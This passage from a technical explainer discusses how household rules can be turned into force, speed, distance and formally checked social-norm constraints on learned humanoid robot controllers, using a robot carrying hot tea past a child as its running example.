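# Turning behavioural rules into constraints on learned humanoid robot controllers

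## How a learned humanoid controller works and where a rule can act on it

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, a head with cameras, two arms with hands and, usually, two legs. Manufacturers choose that shape because homes and workplaces suit human bodies. For decades, engineers hand-wrote most of the software that moved these robots. Neural networks trained on recordings of movement and on simulated practice now control much of their movement. A learned controller is a control system in which at least one layer is a trained network. The trained function inside it, which maps what the robot senses to what it does next, is called a policy.

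A norm is a social, legal or ethical expectation about how a machine in the home should behave. Norms are usually stated loosely, as in "be careful around the children". A constraint is a condition on the robot's states or actions that is precise enough to check and must hold whatever the task. Translating a norm into a constraint is difficult, and so is making a trained network satisfy the constraint.

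Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942) introduced three laws for robots: a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists explaining in 2009 why they could not build in these laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have partly removed this objection, because a model that plans a robot's work can take a list of rules as ordinary text (a robot constitution) and plan accordingly. However, the text reaches only the part of the system that processes language, and the motors still need numerical commands.

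A household example shows how much depends on that gap. A humanoid carries a mug of hot tea across a living room to a seated adult while a child plays nearby. The household has five rules:

1. Contact with a person stays below the limits at which it injures.
2. The robot slows as it nears a person.
3. Hot liquid never passes above a person.
4. The robot touches nobody without consent.
5. The robot stops when told.

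A waiter follows all five rules without much thought. Whether a robot can follow them depends on which layer of its controller has the information each rule needs and whether that layer can act in time.

### From the request to the motors

The top layer is a reasoning model that plans. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, this planner is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text. It breaks a request into steps, sends each one in words to the layer below, and determines when it is complete. For the tea, the steps might be "pick up the mug", "walk to the armchair" and "hand over the mug".

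The planner sits above a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs continuous numbers that represent the robot's actions. The planner calls the VLA as a tool, much as a chatbot calls a search engine. The VLA cuts the instruction into segments of a few seconds each. The 1.5 version can also write a short "thinking trace" before the robot moves, with phrases such as "move the gripper to the left". An engineer can read the trace, which helps, but only the numbers specify the path, so a phrase like that doesn't show how far the mug will be from the child's head.

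Gemini Robotics 2 kept this division of labour. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that controls an entire humanoid, whereas earlier versions moved only the upper body for table-top tasks. The accompanying planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, also controls whole humanoids.

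Walking with a full mug requires a faster layer, because every reach of the arm shifts the robot's balance. This layer, the whole-body controller, turns movement goals into joint commands while keeping the robot upright. In *Helix*, from the humanoid maker Figure, the reasoning layer updates 7 to 9 times a second and the layer that produces movements updates 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer version that adds a learned whole-body controller, System 0, which runs 1,000 times a second. Below these layers, a motor loop at each joint compares the commanded position or torque with the measured one and corrects the current, usually at a similar rate or faster.

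A child running at 2 metres per second covers 22 to 29 centimetres between two updates of the reasoning layer, one centimetre between updates at 200 a second, and two millimetres at 1,000 a second. The real delay is longer, since each layer also needs time to compute its output. When the Gemini Robotics Team tested whether models running five times a second could detect success in real time, slow answers were often out of date before they could be used. The newer planner is better at timing, but *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) still gives an average error of 0.96 seconds when the planner has to find the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. That is good enough for moving from one step of a task to the next, but a poor basis for keeping tea away from a running child.

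Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that slow planning and fast correction can work side by side, provided that their outputs stay consistent. A robot that keeps moving while it computes its next decision needs a way to tell when a new observation should cancel the old sequence of actions. Otherwise, it may apply a rule about people using an outdated observation.

Google DeepMind's planner passes the VLA a sentence, which a person or another program can inspect and block. Figure's reasoning layer instead passes the next network a latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning the two networks learned during training, so a rule written in words can't be applied to it directly.

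### Why a policy has no line to edit

To make a robot with hand-written software slow down near people, an engineer would find where the program sets the hand's speed and add a condition that caps it when a person is closer than one metre. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of C++ with System 0, a network of ten million parameters. The robot's speed near a person depends on all of these parameters together rather than on any single one, and adjusting them to make the robot gentler in one situation may change its gait in another.

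A pure VLA also cannot refuse a task in words, because it outputs only actions. The benchmark in *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which gives robots household tasks that would cause harm, therefore counts a VLA as refusing if the gripper stays within 3 centimetres of its start and touches nothing. From outside, it is hard to tell whether such a robot is refusing or stuck.

A policy does whatever scored well on its training measure, rather than following rules. In imitation learning, the training data are demonstrations, often from people who steer the robot remotely. If π(o, ℓ) is the movement the policy outputs given an observation o and an instruction ℓ, and a is the movement the human operator made, training adjusts the policy's parameters to minimise the average of ‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖². Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of such demonstrations with what it calls a "standard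 regression loss", of which this squared difference is the most common form.

The formula has no term for harm, so a three-centimetre error towards the child's head counts the same as one away from it. Careful operators' recordings reflect their care, and the policy may learn some of it. But if no operator ever carried a mug past a child, the recordings contain no example of going round one, and the policy's behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

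In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to maximise their expected total. Engineers usually run this process in simulation, where falls do no damage. Figure trained System 0 this way, in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, to reproduce over 1,000 hours of human motion. A reward for tracking human motion and staying upright produces a robot that moves well, but training accounts for things like spilled tea or nearby children only if someone includes them in the reward.

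A rule can be written in as a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint may never be broken. If c is the amount by which contact force exceeds its limit, for example, then c ≤ 0 must hold at every moment. A soft constraint may be traded against task success. It is usually written as a penalty, so that training maximises reward minus λ times the violation, where λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose a delivered mug earns 10 points, a detour round the child loses 4 for the extra time, and passing the mug over the child incurs a penalty of 3. The best policy then passes the mug over the child, because that scores 7 and the detour scores 6. A larger λ would reverse the choice in this case, but a large enough gain in reward could still outweigh the penalty. Asimov's *Runaround* is built on the same weakness. Its robot circles a fuel source endlessly because an order draws it in and danger drives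 it off.

Most of the evidence that a policy can complete its tasks and still act unsafely comes from simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated runs against formal safety conditions. Table-top policies that completed more than 90% of their tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety condition. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of safe conduct. However, these figures do not measure how often a humanoid would hurt someone, since many violations are presumably minor knocks against objects.

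### Four places where a rule can enter

Developers can first apply a rule during training, by removing dangerous demonstrations, recording careful ones, or adding a penalty to the reward. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a version of its VLA that runs on the robot itself, lists safety filtering as part of data preparation. Such training shapes every movement without slowing the controller. However, it makes the robot more likely to follow a rule without guaranteeing that it will, and a household that wants a different rule must wait for the model to be retrained.

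Changing the planner's instructions is far easier, since it means editing a sentence. The planner is also the layer best placed to recognise that a mug is hot or that an adult has said no. Hansen and Xu found that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. But a planner cannot guarantee that the robot will move as instructed. In the long robot-arm tasks described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 22% of subtasks failed. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points of this and misjudged completion for 4. The remaining 9 came from the VLA failing to carry out the planner's instructions, which a rule in the planner's prompt would not prevent.

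A safety filter acts lower in the controller, checking each proposed movement and changing any that would lead to a forbidden state. It can run at the speed of the control loop and does not depend on how the policy was trained. It needs the rule as a formula and the positions of the people.

Hardware limits are the last layer. They cap motor torque or speed, or stop the robot through a circuit that works independently of the networks. They still apply when every model above them is wrong, but they don't adjust to context, so a torque limit is the same whether the hand holds a cushion or boiling water.

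In its model card, Google DeepMind recommends using several of these together, with a reasoning model for semantic safety (avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean), low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms. The card does not cover the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control, because the tests mainly covered two-armed robots standing in place, so safety evidence for a humanoid that walks while carrying tea has to come from elsewhere.

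Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together stop most accidents. This works only if the holes are in different places. If the armchair hides the child from the cameras, then the planner, the VLA and the safety filter all miss the child at once, and only the hardware limit is unaffected. Google DeepMind states that its top-layer models' ability to stop work when a person enters the area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card for the newer planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to rely on the models for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The planner's ability to halt for people is therefore useful, but something else has to guarantee that the robot stops.

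### Which layer can keep which rule

A controller needs different information to follow each of the five rules. Physical limits concern quantities that sensors can measure or estimate, such as force, speed and distance. Situation-dependent prohibitions depend on what things are. Sermanet and colleagues give the examples of a soft toy on a hot stove and peanuts for a person with a nut allergy, and note that nobody can list all such cases. Social norms depend on what people want and have agreed to, which cameras can't measure directly.

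| Rule | Kind | What the controller must know | Where it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact below injury limits | Physical limit | Force, speed, part of the body touched | Hardware limits, whole-body controller, check on each action |
| 2. Slow near people | Physical limit | Distance to each person | Check on each action; training for smoothness |
| 3. No hot liquid above a person | Situation-dependent prohibition | That the liquid is hot, and who is beneath it | Planner to recognise the case, check on each action to keep the path clear |
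| 4. No touching without consent | Social norm | Whether this person agreed to this contact | Planner to ask and interpret, check on each action to prevent contact |
| 5. Stop when told | Social norm with a physical part | That someone gave the order | Planner for speech, a wired button, whole-body controller to carry it out |

Rule 1 is the clearest candidate for a hard constraint, and the only rule that hardware can largely enforce without knowing what is in the room. Rule 2 can be partly soft, because a household may accept a slower delivery with a wider margin or a faster one with a narrower margin, as long as some speed limit applies close to the body.

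Rule 3 needs two layers of the controller. The planner can recognise that the tea is hot once, before the robot lifts the mug. A faster geometric check then has to keep the mug out of the space above the child, and it must run many times a second because the child moves. The planner therefore has to pass down the label "hot" in a form that the fast check can use. If the planner mistakes the tea for cold water, the check won't protect the child, even if it runs correctly.

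Rule 4, on consent, has the same structure, but its first half is more difficult. The adult may agree to a hand on the arm but not on the shoulder, or may agree and then pull back. Most people would also want some exceptions, such as letting the robot steady the adult without asking if they stumble. A formally hard constraint allows such an exception only if somebody wrote it in beforehand.

Rule 5 is harder to implement than it sounds. A microphone has to pick up a spoken "stop" and a model has to interpret it, in a room where a child may be shouting the same word in a game. A button that cuts power to the motors avoids the need to interpret speech, but a two-legged robot falls when it loses power, and this one is holding hot tea. The whole-body controller therefore has to keep working after the order to stop.

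## Turning "do no harm" into limits on force, speed and distance

Rule 1 keeps contact below the level that causes injury. A controller cannot measure injury, so the rule must be expressed in quantities it can measure or estimate, such as force and speed. Factory engineers have needed such limits since robot arms began to work beside people without a cage. Their main source is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It gives the maximum force and pressure that a robot may apply to each region of the body.

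ISO has since merged the specification into ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that the new edition took nearly eight years. Part 2 now requires contact to be limited, although the table of thresholds for 29 body regions is in an informative annex, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains. The limits did not change. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) notes that manufacturers can no longer call a robot collaborative in itself, because only a particular application can qualify. An arm judged safe for handing over a cushion therefore needs a new assessment before it hands over tea.

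The limits depend on whether the body part can move out of the way. In a clamping contact, which the standard calls quasi-static, the robot traps a body part against something and keeps pressing. In a brief impact, or transient contact, the robot bumps a body part that can recoil, and the load lasts less than half a second. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, so the limit for a brief impact is twice the clamping limit, except for the skull, forehead and face, which get no increase. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the standard's clamping limit as 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, so the limit for a brief impact is 280 N.

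### How firm the injury data are

The thresholds mark where pain begins, not where injury begins. Data on slight injuries are scarce because most injury research uses cadavers, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents. Pain is easier to study. Researchers at the University of Mainz slowly pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person reported pain. Zanella and colleagues accept pain as a cautious substitute for injury, assuming that pressure too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure.

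Volunteer tests at the Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg raise some doubt about that assumption. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) describes a pilot study in which a pendulum struck people's arms and hands at gradually increasing speed until a bruise or swelling appeared. Pain began at a higher force and pressure than injury did, so a person could bruise before feeling pain. The groups had at most 14 people and the injuries were minor, but the result means that a pain threshold does not automatically leave a safety margin.

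The force limits have a weaker basis than the Mainz pressure data. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, write that the existing limits, and the stiffness values that describe how far tissue gives under load, came from a literature survey and had not been verified in experiments on people. Fraunhofer's preliminary figures for the breastbone were 60 N for clamping and 120 N for impact, less than half of the standard's 140 N and 280 N for the chest. The doubling rule did not hold consistently either, since the ratio of impact to clamping force was about 1.1 at the temple and 2.4 on the back of the hand.

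Force alone is also a poor guide when the object is narrow. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV (2019), explains that force limits apply to blunt robot surfaces and pressure limits to semi-sharp ones, since a smaller contact area causes pain at a lower force. The Mainz threshold for the breastbone, for example, is 120 N per square centimetre, or 240 after doubling. A mug rim touching the chest over half a square centimetre would reach the doubled threshold at 120 N, well below the 280 N that a flat palm could apply.

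### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot must already be moving slowly enough when it touches someone, because it cannot rely on feeling the contact and then stopping. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that early systems that stopped on contact reacted too slowly to reduce the first spike in force by much. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, put the first phase of contact at 10 to 20 milliseconds, during which the robot's inertia determines the force and feedback cannot lower the peak.

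To find that speed, the standard reduces the collision to two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass m_robot moving at speed v. The person is a mass m_human at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, at which point both masses move at the same speed. Since momentum is conserved, that common speed is

v* = m_robot · v / (m_robot + m_human).

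The moving masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The difference is

½ · m_robot · v² − ½ · (m_robot + m_human) · v*² = ½ · μ · v², where μ = (1/m_robot + 1/m_human)⁻¹.

The spring has stored this energy. A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/(2k), and setting the two expressions equal gives

F = v√(μk), or v_max = F_max / √(μk).

ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because any bounce comes after the peak.

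For the chest, the standard uses k = 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective body mass of 40 kg. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of the load, so an arm with 19 kg of moving parts holding a 0.5 kg mug has an effective mass of 10 kg. Then μ = (1/10 + 1/40)⁻¹ = 8 kg, √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 447, and v_max = 280/447 ≈ 0.63 m/s, about half normal walking pace. At this speed the modelled chest compresses by 11 mm and absorbs 1.6 J.

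Heavier robots have to move more slowly:

| Effective mass of the robot | Chest free to recoil, 280 N | Chest unable to recoil, 140 N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 20 kg | 0.48 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 30 kg | 0.43 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 60 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

When the chest can recoil, doubling the robot's mass from 10 to 20 kg lowers the permitted speed by less than a quarter. Even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 0.28 m/s, because μ can never exceed the person's 40 kg. The right-hand column treats a trapped body as immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend, so μ equals the robot's mass and the permitted speed keeps falling toward zero as the robot gets heavier. The standard lowers the force limit for clamping but still uses 40 kg for the person, which gives the lightest robot a limit of 0.31 m/s instead of the 0.28 m/s in the right-hand column. Zanella and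 colleagues warn that the standard's method may underestimate the risk to a trapped person, most of all at the neck, hands and arms.

The adult waiting for the tea sits against the back of an armchair. The upholstery gives a little, but the chest cannot recoil as a standing person's would, so 0.28 m/s is the safer figure.

The calculated speed depends on the force limit and stiffness values used. Replacing the 280 N with Fraunhofer's preliminary 120 N would cut the free-recoil speed from 0.63 to 0.27 m/s. Even that figure is rough, since Behrens and Zimmermann caution against combining new force limits with the old stiffness values. Tests on real robots can also lead to much lower speed limits than the formula gives. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, drove a KUKA arm into a force gauge at five speeds, ten times each. For their task they settled on 0.10 m/s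 for the chest and 0.05 m/s for the skull. They applied the stricter clamping limits and included downward movements that could squeeze a hand, which explains part of the gap. A manufacturer should treat 0.63 m/s as a first estimate that needs testing and is probably too high.

### How far away the robot has to start slowing

A robot that always moved at 0.28 m/s would be safe for most chests and tiresome to live with. Rule 2 asks for something better, namely that the robot slows only as it nears a person. The industrial method for this is speed and separation monitoring. The robot may move fast as long as the person is farther away than a protective separation distance:

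S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can travel before the robot has reacted and stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot travels while it is still reacting.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is how far a hand or foot can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the error in the robot's own position.

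If the robot cannot measure how fast the person is moving, the standard assumes 1.6 m/s at distances above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below.

Suppose the robot's hand approaches at 0.8 m/s, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 metres in those 0.7 seconds. The hand covers 0.24 metres while the robot reacts and 0.16 metres while it brakes. Bricher and Müller measured a depth error of about 0.21 metres for a network that estimates people's poses from camera images, and an error of about 0.01 metres for the arm's own position. They leave out C because, with a depth camera, the position error already covers it. The total is 1.74 metres.

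Reaction time counts twice towards the separation distance, because both the person and the robot keep moving until the robot responds. In this example, every extra half second adds 0.5 × (1.6 + 0.8) = 1.2 metres. Learned perception is slow enough for this delay to matter. From image to reduced speed, Bricher and Müller's system took up to 305 milliseconds with pose estimation and up to 812 milliseconds with a network that labels each part of the body. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.49 metres in 305 milliseconds and 1.30 metres in 812. The slower network located people a few centimetres more accurately, which does not make up for the extra 80 centimetres the person can walk before the robot slows.

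Harder braking would shorten the stopping distance but could spill the tea the robot is carrying. When a mug decelerates at a metres per second squared, the liquid climbs the front wall by roughly r·a/g, where r is the mug's radius and g is gravity. Stopping from 0.8 m/s in 0.4 seconds means decelerating at 2 m/s², which lifts the tea about 8 millimetres in a mug 8 centimetres wide. Stopping in 0.1 seconds would lift it more than 3 centimetres, and sloshing would add to that. The controller therefore needs a limit on acceleration as well as on force and speed, although this limit conflicts with stopping quickly. A robot that has to keep its balance may need even longer to stop.

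Separation monitoring and force limiting work best together. Bricher and Müller ran their arm at full speed while people were far away and slowed it to the force-limited speed once someone came within the separation distance. The arm finished a screwing task about 15% faster than with a laser scanner and 35% faster than when it always moved slowly. They tested the system with one person on one task and do not present it as certified. For the tea, the same scheme turns rule 2 into speed limits of 0.8 m/s across the open room and 0.28 m/s for the last 1.74 metres to the armchair, which takes about six seconds.

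### Where the method strains on a humanoid

Factory engineers usually know which part of a robot arm could hit which part of the worker. A humanoid can strike someone with a hand, an elbow, a knee or its head, and while one hand holds out the mug, the other elbow may swing towards the child. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains that, in general, a system has to compute the separation distance for every pair of moving robot and human body parts, though the paper's own system treats the person as a single rigid body. Bricher and Müller simplified the robot's shape instead by drawing a box around the whole arm, but a box around a humanoid with its arms out would fill much of a small living room.

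The robot's effective mass is also harder to pin down. Half the moving mass is a rough rule even for an arm on a fixed base, and on a walking robot the whole body moves. A more exact formula gives the mass that a person would feel at the point of contact:

m_u(q) = (uᵀ Λ⁻¹(q) u)⁻¹

Here q is the set of joint angles, u is the direction of the contact, and Λ⁻¹(q) describes how readily the contact point accelerates when something pushes on it. The same hand can feel light when the arm is bent and swings sideways, and heavy when a straight arm pushes along its length with the torso behind it. Zanella and colleagues point out that the simple rule sometimes overestimates the mass, which slows the robot needlessly, and sometimes underestimates it, which permits an unsafe speed. A trained whole-body policy makes this harder because it sets the robot's posture itself, so the effective mass changes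 from moment to moment.

The limits are much lower for contact with the head. Behrens and Elkmann read ISO/TS 15066 as not allowing impacts to the head and neck at all. Zanella and colleagues nevertheless calculated what the pain thresholds would permit for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with nothing in its gripper. Using the standard's estimate of the arm's mass, they found a limit of 0.15 m/s for the face, or 0.10 m/s if the head might be trapped. A robot that cannot identify which body part it might hit has to keep to these limits everywhere. At 0.10 m/s, it would take 40 seconds to cross a four-metre room. Zanella and colleagues estimate that a robot could move more than ten times faster if it reliably recognises an arm or torso that is free to recoil and has an accurate value for its own effective mass.

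None of these limits covers what the robot is holding. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at a 2016 robot safety conference whether a force-limited robot handling a knife was an acceptable application. The same concern applies to hot tea, because a 50 N nudge to the adult's chest is well within the limit but could still tip the mug into their lap. How badly the tea scalds someone depends on its temperature, its volume and where it lands, so the household needs rule 3 as well as rule 1.

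Children are the hardest case. Behrens and Zimmermann's data come from people of working age, because they are the ones who work with robots, and the Mainz volunteers were also adults. Changing only the body mass in the formula, from 40 kg to a child's 15 kg, lowers μ from 8 to 6 kg and raises the permitted speed from 0.63 to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body gives way more easily. This higher speed is dangerous because the calculation still uses the force limit and stiffness of an adult chest, and nobody has supplied the corresponding values for a child.

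Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into a dummy the size of a three-to-five-year-old, one metre tall and weighing 15 kg. At 3.1 m/s, the risk of serious chest injury was 32% with the 60 kg version of the robot and 51% with a 133 kg version. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, they found no significant risk of serious head or chest injury from the impact itself. However, in 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy fell and hit the ground hard enough to make a serious head injury more likely than not. A limit on contact force does not account for these falls, because a push too gentle to hurt may still knock a small child over.

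In a separate simulation, Paez-Granados and Billard found that a blow to the head of a child under 18 kg would cause concussion even at 0.15 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with their own dummy test, in which the head registered very little at 1.0 m/s, although the dummy could not show internal injuries. The 0.15 m/s figure is better treated as a warning than as a limit. Designers should still plan for head contact, because a humanoid carrying a mug at waist height has its hand at about the level of a small child's head.

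The limits also apply to relative speed, so a child who runs into the robot at 2 m/s exceeds all of them even if the robot is standing still. Soft surfaces can reduce the impact in such cases, where control cannot help. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, a rubber covering cut the head's peak acceleration by up to 82%.

### Building injury knowledge into the controller

A table of fixed limits makes the robot plan for the worst case. Sami Haddadin and colleagues proposed giving the controller injury data instead, in the 2012 paper *A truly safely moving robot has to know what injury it may cause*. To collect such data, researchers strike pig tissue, which resembles human soft tissue, with objects of different mass, speed and shape, and medical experts grade the damage. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* summarises the result as a record of which combinations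 of mass, speed and shape lead to injury. While the robot moves, the controller computes its effective mass in the direction of travel, looks up the highest speed permitted for that mass and shape, and slows down if the robot is moving faster. Enforcing this speed limit on a trained policy requires another mechanism.

*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) extends the approach to the human hand, using pigs' feet as a substitute. The impactor with the smallest contact area caused the most severe injuries, including cuts and damage to tendon and bone. If a robot could predict whether it would hit a finger or the hand, it could in theory move up to eight times faster, provided that people accept marks on the skin. The speed limit therefore depends partly on an ethical choice. A factory may accept such marks for trained employees, but parents probably would not accept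 them for a child.

The approach suits a humanoid better than a single speed limit does, because it accounts for changing posture and the object in the hand. It also requires more from perception, because the robot has to know the shape of whatever it has picked up and predict which part of a person's body it might touch. An error in either makes the robot use the wrong row of the table.

Control can still help after the first peak, when a person may be trapped. Škerlj and Haddadin built a set of reflexes for a Panda arm that take over in less than 0.1 milliseconds. One relieves the clamping force by making the arm go limp, except for supporting its own weight. Another pulls the hand back 9 centimetres and keeps its orientation fixed so a held object doesn't tilt. This second reflex is clearly better for a robot carrying a full mug, but they tested it on a fixed arm, not a robot with legs.

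### The standard for robots in the home

The German standards body DIN describes ISO 10218 as covering only industrial environments, so it does not apply in a living room. DIN describes ISO 13482 as its complement. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. A humanoid that carries tea counts as a mobile servant. A separate draft standard covers robots that have to balance.

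ISO is replacing that edition with *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which it listed in mid-2026 as a final draft awaiting formal approval. The new version widens the scope from personal care robots to all personal and commercial service robots, but excludes industrial and medical uses. It takes account of the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and adds material on functional safety, which is the reliability of the systems meant to prevent harm.

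Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, considers the revision too weak. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise from how people and robots react to each other. Lee also argues that children, older people, visitors and pets are normal in a home and should not be treated as edge cases. The article asks whose movements and risk tolerance the standard should treat as normal, and notes that older adults, often the intended users, have little part in writing it.

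A committee could answer part of this criticism with better data, for example by adding a column for children to the table of force limits. Those data will take a long time to gather because researchers cannot ethically test young children's pain thresholds by pressing a probe against them until it hurts. Until then, a manufacturer has to choose the limits for children itself and justify them in its risk assessment. A cautious manufacturer would let the robot come close to a child only when necessary and pad the parts that could reach the child's head.

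## Writing social norms as rules a machine can check

Injury and stopping distance can be measured in physical units, so engineers can turn rules 1 and 2 into limits on force, speed and distance. Consent has no unit, and "above a person" can't be measured until someone decides how far to the side still counts. Before a program can check rules 3 and 4, people have to agree on what the words mean, and then an engineer has to write that agreement in a form the program can evaluate while the robot moves.

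One method for writing social norms as rules a machine can check is SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a procedure for collecting these rules in 2022, and Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues then developed a language for writing them and tools for checking them. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe the whole process in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. Their example is ALMI, a research project in which a wheeled robot with an arm helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help if the person falls.

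### From a norm to a trigger, a response and a deadline

Developers start by listing what the robot can sense and do. A camera, for example, raises privacy questions that would not arise without one. A norm can also require a new ability, since a robot cannot fulfil a duty of care towards someone who falls if it cannot contact anyone.

The people affected then discuss what they want from the robot, together with ethicists, lawyers, regulators and developers. The ALMI team chose its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The group begins with broad principles, such as respect for a person's autonomy, and chooses an observable proxy for each one. In ALMI, the proxy for autonomy is the person's assent, which speech recognition detects.

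Each finished rule has a trigger and a response, usually with a deadline and sometimes with exceptions. For example, when the ALMI robot finds someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call during those four minutes.

Rule 4 can take the same form. Suppose the robot wants to steady the adult's wrist while they take the mug. After talking to the adult and the child's parents, an engineer might write:

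```
when ContactPlanned and (not consentHolds)
     then AskConsent within 3 seconds

when ConsentRefused
     then not TouchPerson within 10 minutes
     unless personFalling
```

Every term in these rules now needs a link to something the robot can sense.

| Term | What the robot could measure | How the measurement can fail |
|---|---|---|
| ContactPlanned | The predicted path of the hand ends on someone's body | A policy may output the movement with no separate plan to inspect |
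| consentHolds | This person agreed to this kind of touch and has not withdrawn | The "yes" was an answer to a different question |
| ConsentRefused | A spoken "no", a shaken head, a hand pulled away | The "no" came from the television or the child |
| personFalling | The trunk drops quickly | The adult bent down to pick up a toy |

Timing also complicates consent. Calinescu and colleagues point out that people may renew consent only every few days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second. The robot therefore has to store each agreement with its scope and an expiry date. Someone who needs help getting up every morning would not want to be asked each time, but consent given last month is weak evidence of what they want today.

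### Finding rules that clash

Rules that each seem sensible can be impossible to follow together. Another ALMI rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds one minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids any call before minute four.

A toolkit called SLEEC-TK finds such conflicts automatically. It translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for the order and timing of events, and searches for situations in which the robot cannot obey both rules of a pair. It also finds redundant rules, which the robot always obeys by obeying another rule. For example, a rule to ask for consent within ten seconds is redundant if another rule requires the robot to ask within three.

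Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the smoke conflict by shortening the ban on calling from four minutes to one, so that the robot always has at least a minute to report the fire. But then the robot also has to respect a person's refusal for only one minute when they fall and there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict and kept the four-minute ban in other cases. The software can find the conflict, but people still have to judge the drawbacks of each repair.

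A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules at once. Its users list outcomes that the robot must avoid and functions that must remain possible. In ALMI, this kind of check shows that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because the rules ban calling without the person's assent and someone unconscious cannot give it. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to responsive people. The robot then needs a way to tell whether a person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

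The two consent rules above have the opposite fault, because neither stops the robot from touching an adult who does not answer the question. LEGOS-SLEEC could reveal this gap only if someone had thought to list touching a silent person as an outcome to avoid.

Engineers can also check whether a robot's design follows the rules. In one ALMI example, the design let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it dealt with an emergency. The verification tool produced a sequence of events in which five minutes passed between the fall and the call, one minute more than the rule allows. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) instead gives SLEEC rules a logical form that standard solvers can process on existing robot development platforms.

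The ALMI tool checks a diagram of the robot's behaviour that engineers drew by hand, but a trained policy has no such diagram. The check can therefore show that the logic around the policy triggers the request for consent at the right moment, but not that the policy will keep the hand still while the robot waits for the answer.

### Rules 3 and 4 in temporal logic

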